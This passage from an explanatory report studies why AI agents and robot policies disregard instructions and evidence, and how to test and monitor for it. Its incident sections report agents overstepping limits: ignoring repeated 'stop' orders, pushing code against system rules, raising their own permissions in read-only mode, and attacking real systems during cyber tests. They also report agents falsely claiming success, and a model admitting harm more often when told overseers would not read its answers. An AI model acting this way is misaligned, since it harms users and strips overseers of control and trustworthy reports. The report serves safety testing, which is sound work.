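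They also had to check that the model's answers still made sense. One edit seemed to raise compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the answers were repetitive loops. The percentages in the table exclude broken answers. The steering experiment used only one model, and the conflicts were about simple matters such as tense and list format, so the same directions might not work for a safety rule.

### Using internal evidence with a swap test

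For a robot that fetches the ketchup when someone asks for the milk, these tools can narrow down the fault. Testers can use a probe first, then copy in activity from a run in which the robot did fetch the milk:

| What testers find | Where the problem probably lies | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No probe can recover the request | Before the network, or in its first layers | Check that the instruction reaches the network intact |
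| A probe can recover it, but copied activity from the instruction's words has no effect | Between the instruction and the movements | Train in scenes where only the instruction identifies the task |
| Copied activity moves the arm towards the milk, but the ordinary instruction does not | The request is too weak, or the scene outweighs it | Strengthen the request or weaken the competing cue |

Zhang and colleagues used this last approach when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action in π0.5. The arm then reached relocated objects more than twice as often. They could not have identified that route with a swap test alone.

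If switching off part of a network has no effect, the network may still use the information that part carries, because networks often hold the same information elsewhere. Grant and colleagues switched off individual features, which are recurring patterns of activity that they had linked to objects, movements or places. This had no effect on success in 92% of tests in OpenVLA-OFT and 28% in SmolVLA. The features without an effect may have been unimportant, or others may have carried the same information, as with the robot that had two distance sensors. The maze agent also had ways of tracking cheese beyond the eleven channels.

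A strong effect also doesn't prove that an agent normally uses the information. Copied activity can create a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which is also a problem when choosing a replacement for a missing input. In one of the layers that Grant and colleagues overwrote in π0.5, only 9.1% of the copied activity fell within the range that covered 95% of normal activity. Random activity was at least as unusual but didn't make the robot do task A, so unusualness alone can't explain why the copied activity did. But a network may still respond differently to such an edit than to an ordinary instruction.

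That difference can be large. Llama 8B followed the system message in 53.0% of the selected conflicts with the edit, but in only 13.2% without it. The edit shows that the model could have complied more often, but a developer using the unedited model would get the lower rate. For the same reason, software that monitors such signals during use would need to be checked against the model's behaviour. Testers still have to ask the robot for the milk in ordinary words and watch where its arm goes to find out whether it will fetch it.

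## Reports from deployed systems

Deployed agents face situations that no one thought to test, and their mistakes can do lasting damage. In McMillan's experiment, a coding agent that neglected its instructions left out a comment. By contrast, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding agent in ordinary use that ran a command that deleted an entire online service, including two and a half years of student submissions.

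Unlike experiments, reports like this usually don't include a rerun of the same session with an input changed, so it is hard to tell what the agent was responding to. They also usually don't include how many similar sessions went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. For example, 300 user reports of agents ignoring an order to stop would mean a failure rate of 10% if agents received 3,000 such orders, but 0.001% if they received 30 million.

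### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI along with misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. Language models then filtered the posts:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
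| Posts that a fast model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The score measured the strength and credibility of the evidence for "scheming", which the researchers define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers intend. But a post could qualify by showing only an action against the user's wishes or only an attempt to hide something. Of the 698 incidents, only 30 scored 7 or more, while 516 scored 5, which meant the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt.

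Two people also scored 52 of the posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.70. The model and both people saw only the posts, so they could all agree and still be wrong if a screenshot left out something important.

The number of separate incidents is approximate. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although their own descriptions suggest that two posts were about one deleted database, two about one wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up. The database deletion also seems to be one the press covered in July 2025, before the study period. A few such errors would hardly change the total.

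The paper does not give separate totals for ignored instructions and deception. Its scoring rules probably also excluded many cases of simple neglect, because they required the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and an agent that overlooks an instruction often appears to have made one.

A smaller collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, gives a partial answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, so at most 19 involved overreach alone. But an agent can overreach without breaking an explicit instruction. The cases also aren't a representative sample, since 18 came from METR's own tests, chosen because they were interesting, and 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models.

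### Possible reasons for a five-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI does not explain all of the rise in incidents.

Neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Several widely used agents came out during the study, including OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's email, files and other tools. If people had used agents three times as much and become 1.6 times as likely to post evidence of a failure, reported incidents would have risen 4.8-fold even if agents were no less reliable.

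Use was growing fast. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Registrations do not measure how many tasks agents carried out, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

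The same project recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The July count is close to the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, so unless the method changed, the count had fallen by June and then recovered.

### Three agents that broke explicit instructions

An agent may break an instruction because the instruction is no longer in its context, because something else outweighs it, or because the agent misreads what the instruction covers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues briefly describe several cases based on users' posts, and the possible explanations differ from case to case.

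The most widely shared case, with 112 posts, involved an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Summarizing the conversation could have removed an earlier rule, though it is less likely to have removed a message the user had just sent. But the messages may have reached the model only after it had finished a batch of deletions. If they arrived in time, the model may have given more weight to the unfinished task, or interpreted "stop" as applying to only one step.

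In another case, a coding agent based on Google's Gemini sent code to a live project, although its system instructions prohibited this without the user's permission. Scaffolds usually include the system instructions in every request to the model, so the rule was probably still in context. The agent may have given more weight to the user's request to get the work done, or it may have mistaken an earlier approval for permission. The researchers suggest that coding agents may have acquired their own goal of continuing to code, but an agent that gave too much weight to the user's request would behave the same way.

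The third agent, OpenAI's Codex, was running in read-only mode. It mentioned the restriction in its written reasoning, but then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. If the screenshot is genuine, the restriction was still in the context. The agent may have given it too little weight, or mistaken it for a technical obstacle instead of something the user wanted.

To decide between such explanations, someone would have to restart the session just before the mistake and change one thing, such as when the instruction arrives. That requires a full log, which a screenshot does not provide.

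Even the people closest to an incident may disagree about its cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service to misaligned actions by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. But Amazon blamed user error, according to the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026).

### False reports of success

Shapira and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so they had the logs. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, a group chat and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

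In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system's state showed that it had not. For example, some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

In one of the eleven case studies, an agent called Ash agreed to keep a researcher's made-up password secret. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, later asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash did so and announced that the reset was complete. It had lost access to its mail but had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

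An agent that falsely reports success has disregarded an input only if its context already contained evidence that the task had failed. Otherwise, it may never have checked the result, or a command may have succeeded at something narrower than the task. For example, resetting an email program on one computer does not delete the copies of the emails on a server.

An agent with incomplete instructions can also appear to disregard its inputs. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages. They had not told it to answer each message only once, and they eventually limited it to unread emails.

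The study shows that these failures can happen with real tools, but it was not designed to estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues also let many people give the agents instructions, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

### When a false statement conflicts with true evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had the full logs, so it could re-run parts of the incidents with different inputs.

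The models' instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The evidence they gathered there was true, and much of it contradicted the instructions.

It was reasonable for the models to rely on the instructions at first. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that everything it can reach is simulated, and each new observation is twice as likely if the systems are real. One observation would leave the odds at about 500 to 1, but ten independent ones would make them roughly even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A model that still assigns a high probability to simulation after many such observations is giving the evidence too little weight.

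Claude Mythos 5 remained confident for most of its session. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not consider the question for the other 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because the copies had not seen the false statement and the researchers asked them directly, but it shows that the model could plainly recognise the evidence.

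Anthropic then restarted the session just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and made the latest evidence look more clearly real. The model stated that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. Zhang and Li's agents made a similar error when they noticed that a gene was missing and chose it anyway.

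The model did respond to a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. With that line present, it never continued by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The original instructions had not specified which systems the model was allowed to touch, and the model never stopped without a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. When Anthropic added this reminder as the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When three more of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the figure was only 40%, a much faster decline than McMillan found in coding sessions.

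Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise's network and had almost the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic tested which information would have changed its behaviour:

| Information added | Runs in which the model still engaged with the target |
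|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| A firmer prohibition in the user's message | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, and its error was about permission. If Anthropic had tested only evidence that the company was real, the model would have seemed to ignore that evidence.

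### The agents' own explanations

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, the company had decided that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

The models' answers to later questions were no more reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told that nobody overseeing the test would read them. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. The OpenClaw agent also admitted afterwards that it had violated its user's instructions, but the user already knew that, and the admission does not explain why it happened.

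Anthropic's re-runs are better evidence, though they have weaknesses too. They started from logs that already contained many of the model's earlier steps, which may have encouraged it to continue. Anthropic was also studying its own models, and has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

Anthropic searched about 481 million logs and found no other incident as serious. The first scan flagged only 9.2 million logs for possible signs of internet access, so the failure rate cannot be taken as 4 in 481 million. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. None of its cybersecurity tests had both given mixed signals about whether the systems were real and set a task that the model could not solve within the permitted systems.

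## Testing for disregarded inputs before deployment

Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined the conditions under which its models failed. Developers can make such gaps less likely by deciding, before they test anything, which inputs an agent should use and what it should do when each one changes. The methods described so far fit together into one procedure:

1. List each input and the behaviour that should depend on it.
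2. Check whether the other inputs predict it in the training data.
3. Train a blind baseline without it.
4. Make null edits, withdrawals and swaps while the agent acts.
5. Where the agent fails, look inside the network for the cause.
6. Repair the agent and test it on swaps it has never met.

Suppose a company wants to test a warehouse robot in this way. A worker says "bring me the tea", speech-recognition software turns the words into text, and a VLA policy takes a box from a shelf bay and delivers it. (The warehouse and its numbers are invented.)

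### What the robot should use

| Input | What should depend on it | Null edit | Withdrawal | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken order | Which box the robot takes | Say "fetch the tea" | Say nothing: it should wait | Ask for the coffee in the same bay |
| Camera | Where it reaches | Dim the lights slightly | Cover the lens: it should stop | Move the tea within the bay |
| Load sensor | How fast it drives | Turn the box round | Unplug the sensor: it should not lift | Put a heavier load in an identical box |
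| "Stop" during a delivery | Whether it keeps moving | Let two workers chat nearby | Cut the microphone: it should halt | Say "stop" instead of "carry on" |

Orders can also specify how to do a job, but the policies tested in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* made little use of such details. The company therefore needs to swap instructions such as "use the back aisle" and "use the front aisle", because a robot could fetch the right box every time and still ignore the route.

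### Checking the training data

The company then checks how often the robot could have guessed the order. Suppose the training recordings cover 40 bays equally. In each of 30 bays, workers asked for only one product. In each of the other ten, they asked for four products equally often. Guo and colleagues' measure of scene entropy gives (10/40) × log₂ 4 = 0.5 bits for these recordings, compared with an average of 0.88 for LIBERO's four suites.

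Something besides the bay, such as the previous delivery or a clock in view, could also reveal the order. To check, the company can train a simple classifier to predict the order from everything else the robot receives. If the classifier is usually right, the robot may not have needed the order even in the ten varied bays.

A blind baseline, trained without orders, could succeed every time in the 30 single-product bays and a quarter of the time in the others, for an overall success rate of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 81%. If the finished robot scores 97%, it must be using the order in some of the varied bays, but the score doesn't show whether it would use the order in the 30 single-product bays.

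### Swapping orders while the robot works

To find out, the company puts several familiar products in each of those 30 bays and asks for one that the robot has never fetched from there. The robot must be able to carry out the order. Jiang and colleagues show that other edits to instructions can be misleading. When they replaced the nouns in LIBERO's Object instructions with random ones, π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%, while random sentences cut it by about a third. A tester could not have learned from either result how rarely the policy fetches a different object on request.

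The company should also change some orders partway through a delivery. Chen and colleagues, who developed the conditional mutual information test for robots, changed the instruction at different points in LIBERO's Goal tasks. Three policies that succeed in over 90% of single tasks often failed to complete the new task. OpenVLA-OFT completed it 25% of the time, MolmoAct 30%, and π0.5 40%.

Suppose the robot fetches the usual box in most of the 30 bays. The company first checks the speech-recognition transcript to see whether the new order reached the policy. If it did, probes and copied activity can help locate the fault, as with the robot that fetched ketchup instead of milk.

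### What 300 successful swaps prove

If a robot fails a fraction *p* of swaps, it will pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 swaps produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* swaps without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the company would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 swaps raises the limit to about 1.6%.

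The trials have to be independent. Ten repeats of one swap with the same starting positions may provide little more evidence than one trial, especially if the policy has no randomness. The limit also applies only to situations like those the company sampled, so if it ran all 300 trials during the day, the limit may not hold for the night shift.

The calculation is no longer valid if the company keeps repairing the robot and repeating the same 300 swaps until it passes. The company could use recordings from half the bays for repairs and save the other half for the final test. If the robot fails that test, the next version needs to be tested on new swaps.

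### How the number of tests grows

Suppose the company wants to run tests with 20 products, six delivery points, five ways of wording an order, four light levels and three loads. That makes 20 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 2.16 million deliveries.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests. It chooses them so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as tea with dim light, or a heavy load with the third delivery point. It needs at least 120 tests here, because each of the 20 products has to go to each of the six delivery points. The method can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are combined, and a single trial of each pair isn't enough to estimate reliably how often that pair fails.

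Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, applied pairwise testing to LIBERO's Goal scene. They combined the scene's objects with phrases such as "put … on …" to get 234 possible instructions, then reduced these to 90. Three of the 90 were training tasks. A language model judged 24 of the other 87 feasible, 62 infeasible and one hazardous. People who reviewed the labels blind agreed on 74.

None of the four policies tested, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. In earlier swap tests, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 could choose correctly among the ten tasks they had learned in this scene. The new instructions combined actions and objects in new ways, so some failures may reflect a lack of skill. But in 43 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its trained tasks, which looks more like substituting a familiar task than failing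 at the requested one. In 13 episodes it created an unrequested hazard. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it.

Testing changes made partway through a task further multiplies the number of runs. Covering every switch between *n* tasks at *k* moments, with *r* repeats, takes *n* × (*n* − 1) × *k* × *r* runs. With 20 moments and ten repeats, ten tasks take 18,000 runs and 20 tasks take 76,000. Testers can reduce this work by using conditional mutual information to find the moments when the instruction has least effect and concentrating on those.

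### Adding the missing instructions

The training data caused much of the robot's trouble, so the company could record workers asking for different products in the 30 single-product bays. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add such examples without new recordings. At points where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction, such as "go to the door", and a simple command that would begin to carry it out, such as "turn left". A separate policy, trained only on simple commands, generates the movement. The training data then includes the same image with several instructions, each paired with different movements.

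The added data roughly doubled success on 27 navigation instructions in real buildings and a park. It improved a robot arm's success by a similar factor when there were distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, it made little difference, as one would expect if the scene alone was enough to identify the task.

The method needs a lot of computing, with about 500,000 instructions added for the arm alone. Many of the labels are also wrong. Human judges rated about 70% of the alternative navigation instructions as correct, and some of the generated movements would probably have ended in a collision. The trained robot still avoided collisions well, but when a person walked in front of it, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and 43% at night. It often failed to return to its task after avoiding the person, which would be a serious weakness in a busy warehouse.

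Chen and colleagues add data only where the instruction has the least effect. Their method, ReSteer, finds a moment in one task with low conditional mutual information, picks a similar stage of another task, and generates a short movement that connects the two. In simulation, they also train the policy on its own successful switches. This raised π0.5's success rate after a change of instruction by about ten percentage points.

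On a real robot arm, they report a success rate of 73%, up from 33% with ordinary fine-tuning. The individual results in the paper average 84% and 40%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large either way. Success on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%. The method relies on dividing tasks into grasping, carrying and placing, so it suits warehouses better than many other workplaces.

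Both methods teach the robot to respond to a new order in a familiar scene. A robot that reaches for where the tea used to be is ignoring the scene rather than the order, so it needs examples in which the same order requires different movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) supplies these by pairing demonstrations in visibly different scenes and training on each pair together.

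### Amplifying the instruction

The company could also leave the trained policy unchanged and strengthen the order's influence while the robot works. In Counterfactual Action Guidance, Fang and colleagues calculate one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*_without + ω (*a*_with − *a*_without).

Suppose the usual box is 10 centimetres to the left and the coffee is to the right. Without an order, the robot plans to move 10 centimetres left. With the order for coffee, it plans to move only 4 centimetres left, so the order shifts the plan 6 centimetres to the right. ω multiplies this shift. If ω is 1.5, the shift becomes 9 centimetres and the robot moves 1 centimetre left. If ω is 3, the shift becomes 18 centimetres and the robot moves 8 centimetres right. If the order makes no difference to the plan, no value of ω will help. A high value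 can also make movements inaccurate.

On swapped tasks in simulation, guidance raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often the policy did the old task from 60.9% of episodes to 36.2%. Guidance used a second network, trained without language, for the comparison. This nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and increased the time to plan a movement from 80 to 133 milliseconds. Using the original policy with a blank instruction instead needed no extra memory but raised success only to 16.8%.

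Guidance worked best when combined with new data. When a real robot had no demonstrations of taking the left-hand cup, it failed all ten trials with or without guidance. After two demonstrations, it succeeded in four trials without guidance and eight with it.

### Shielding the language model

The part of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that produces movements often starts with random weights, so its gradients can damage what the language model has already learned about words and images. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the VLA policy π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

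Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) block those corrections in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. The language model instead learns about movement by predicting simplified actions as if they were words, while still training on ordinary images and text. Freezing the language model completely also protects it, but the resulting robot failed at folding shirts every time because the frozen model had never learned what controlling a robot requires.

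Shielding improved language following when robots put objects into drawers in unfamiliar rooms. The gain was less clear on a set of tabletop tasks, where the shielded policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09. Shielding adds about 20% to the computation in each training step, but the policy needs far fewer steps than π0.

The researchers say that the policy still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. This explanation is plausible, since shielding preserves the policy's ability to understand instructions but adds no new incentive to use them. π0.5, which was trained with a related method, still failed many of the swap tests.

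### Remedies that fell short

Guo and colleagues tried several common remedies in scenes where only the instruction identified the task. A better vision-language model did not solve the problem, and neither did the following changes:

- **Questions about images.** They trained a policy on such questions alongside robot movements, in three versions. After objects changed places, it chose the right object or action at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% without the questions.
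- **LangForce.** This method, which rewards actions that carry information about the instruction, also scored 6.3% after objects changed places. On new descriptions it scored 18.6%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training.
- **More wordings.** Raising the number of wordings per task from one to five improved π0.5's score from 72.8% to 79.0% when objects changed places, but left it at about 32% on new descriptions.
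- **Guidance.** A version of the same amplification lowered π0.5's score even on familiar tasks, from 93.6% to 43.6% when ω was 1.5.

Differences between the scenes may explain why the last result seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. In LIBERO, the scene usually suggests one task, so without an instruction the policy makes a steady prediction, which guidance can steer the policy away from. When a scene allows 16 tasks, the policy has to guess among them, and guidance amplifies the difference from that guess. In the warehouse, guidance might therefore help in the 30 single-product bays and do harm in the other ten.

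Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on only 16 tasks for these comparisons, and they acknowledge that broader data might work better. For the warehouse, recording varied orders in the 30 bays seems like the safest first step because it removes the coincidence that let the robot ignore the order.

### Watching the robot at work

Tests cannot cover every order, so the company will also want software that monitors the robot and stops it when something goes wrong. Most such monitors detect the usual signs of failure, but a robot can disregard an order without showing any of them.

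*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to explain its alarms as well as raise them. It splits a policy's internal activity into features that each track one concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". It learns how these features behave in successful and failed episodes, raises an alarm when their behavior starts to resemble that in failed episodes, and lists the concepts that contributed most. For example, if the robot is about to close its gripper but no feature for being near the bowl is active, the monitor can report that the gripper is closing too early.

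The monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random failed episode as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. For π0.5 in simulation, the monitor scored 0.991 and caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. On a real robot, the monitor's main version scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, which could be due to chance. The failed real-robot attempts were short because an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after each mistake.

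This monitor detects failed tasks rather than disregarded inputs. It was trained on episodes that never reached the last stage of their task, and its concepts describe the robot's state and movements, not whether it has the requested object. If the warehouse robot smoothly delivered tea to a worker who wanted coffee, every feature might look normal. The monitor's explanations are also unreliable, since it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

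*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. A probe estimates how much of the task remains, and an alarm sounds when the robot falls too far behind schedule. The method scored about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. It might miss a robot that fetches the wrong box at the usual speed.

Darwish and colleagues come closer to detecting neglect with a monitor that tracks how much of the policy's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the remaining objects and the gripper. The monitor compares this pattern with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. In simulation, it stopped 87% to 100% of failed episodes and 3% to 5% of successful ones.

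Attention on the wrong box would be a useful warning, but attention is an imperfect guide to what controls a movement. The monitor caught just 40% of one policy's failures when it used only attention to the named objects. The failures in this test also came from rewording familiar instructions, not from swaps, and π0.5 had only 11.

Another approach is to have a separate model check the robot's behaviour against the order. *I-FailSense* (2025) trains a vision-language model on recordings of competent robots paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot lifting one block when the text names another. Delivering tea instead of coffee is the same kind of mismatch. Such a monitor could not show whether the robot had ignored the order or the speech-recognition software had misheard it, but it could stop the delivery in either case.

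Zhang and Li's proof applies here too: a monitor that only watches behaviour cannot detect neglect while the robot happens to be right.

### What developers and regulators ask for

Existing rules mostly concern accuracy, robustness and physical safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to ensure that people can interrupt them. It does not specifically require developers to test whether a system uses a particular input. A company could choose swap tests as one of its measures, or it could choose an ordinary success rate.

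ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots, covers hazards such as collisions and protections such as emergency stops. A robot can meet such requirements while disregarding its instructions. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, VLA policies often failed without breaking any physical safety limit, and some moved steadily while handling objects unrelated to the task.

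System cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models, sometimes include partial tests for disregarded inputs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, includes tests of whether the model keeps to the system message when a user tries to override it. These tests provide direct evidence about one input, but they do not cover the files, tool results and other evidence an agent should use.

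### What could defeat the procedure

The company might overlook a proxy for the spoken order. Suppose the warehouse software lights a lamp beside the product a worker orders. When testers change the spoken order, the lamp changes too. A robot that follows the lamp and ignores the order would pass all 300 swaps, then fail when a bulb burns out. To catch this, the company would have to notice the lamp and change it separately from the order, or search many altered warehouses for failures, as the regret-based methods do in games.

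A random sample can easily miss rare situations. If one order in 1,000 is for a dangerous chemical, there is a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen orders will include none of these. The test would therefore usually fail to catch a robot that always gets such orders wrong. The company should test these orders separately, along with "stop", but it can do this only for dangers it has thought of.

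An agent may also behave differently in a test. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic told it that nobody overseeing the test would read its answers. A robot's test results can be misleading even if it doesn't know it is being tested. If the company records all its repair data in an empty aisle after hours, the robot could learn to listen only when the aisle is empty. Tests in the same aisle would then show a perfect result. To guard against this, the company could slip swapped orders into ordinary working days, with someone ready to stop the robot, and compare the failure rate with that of its planned tests.
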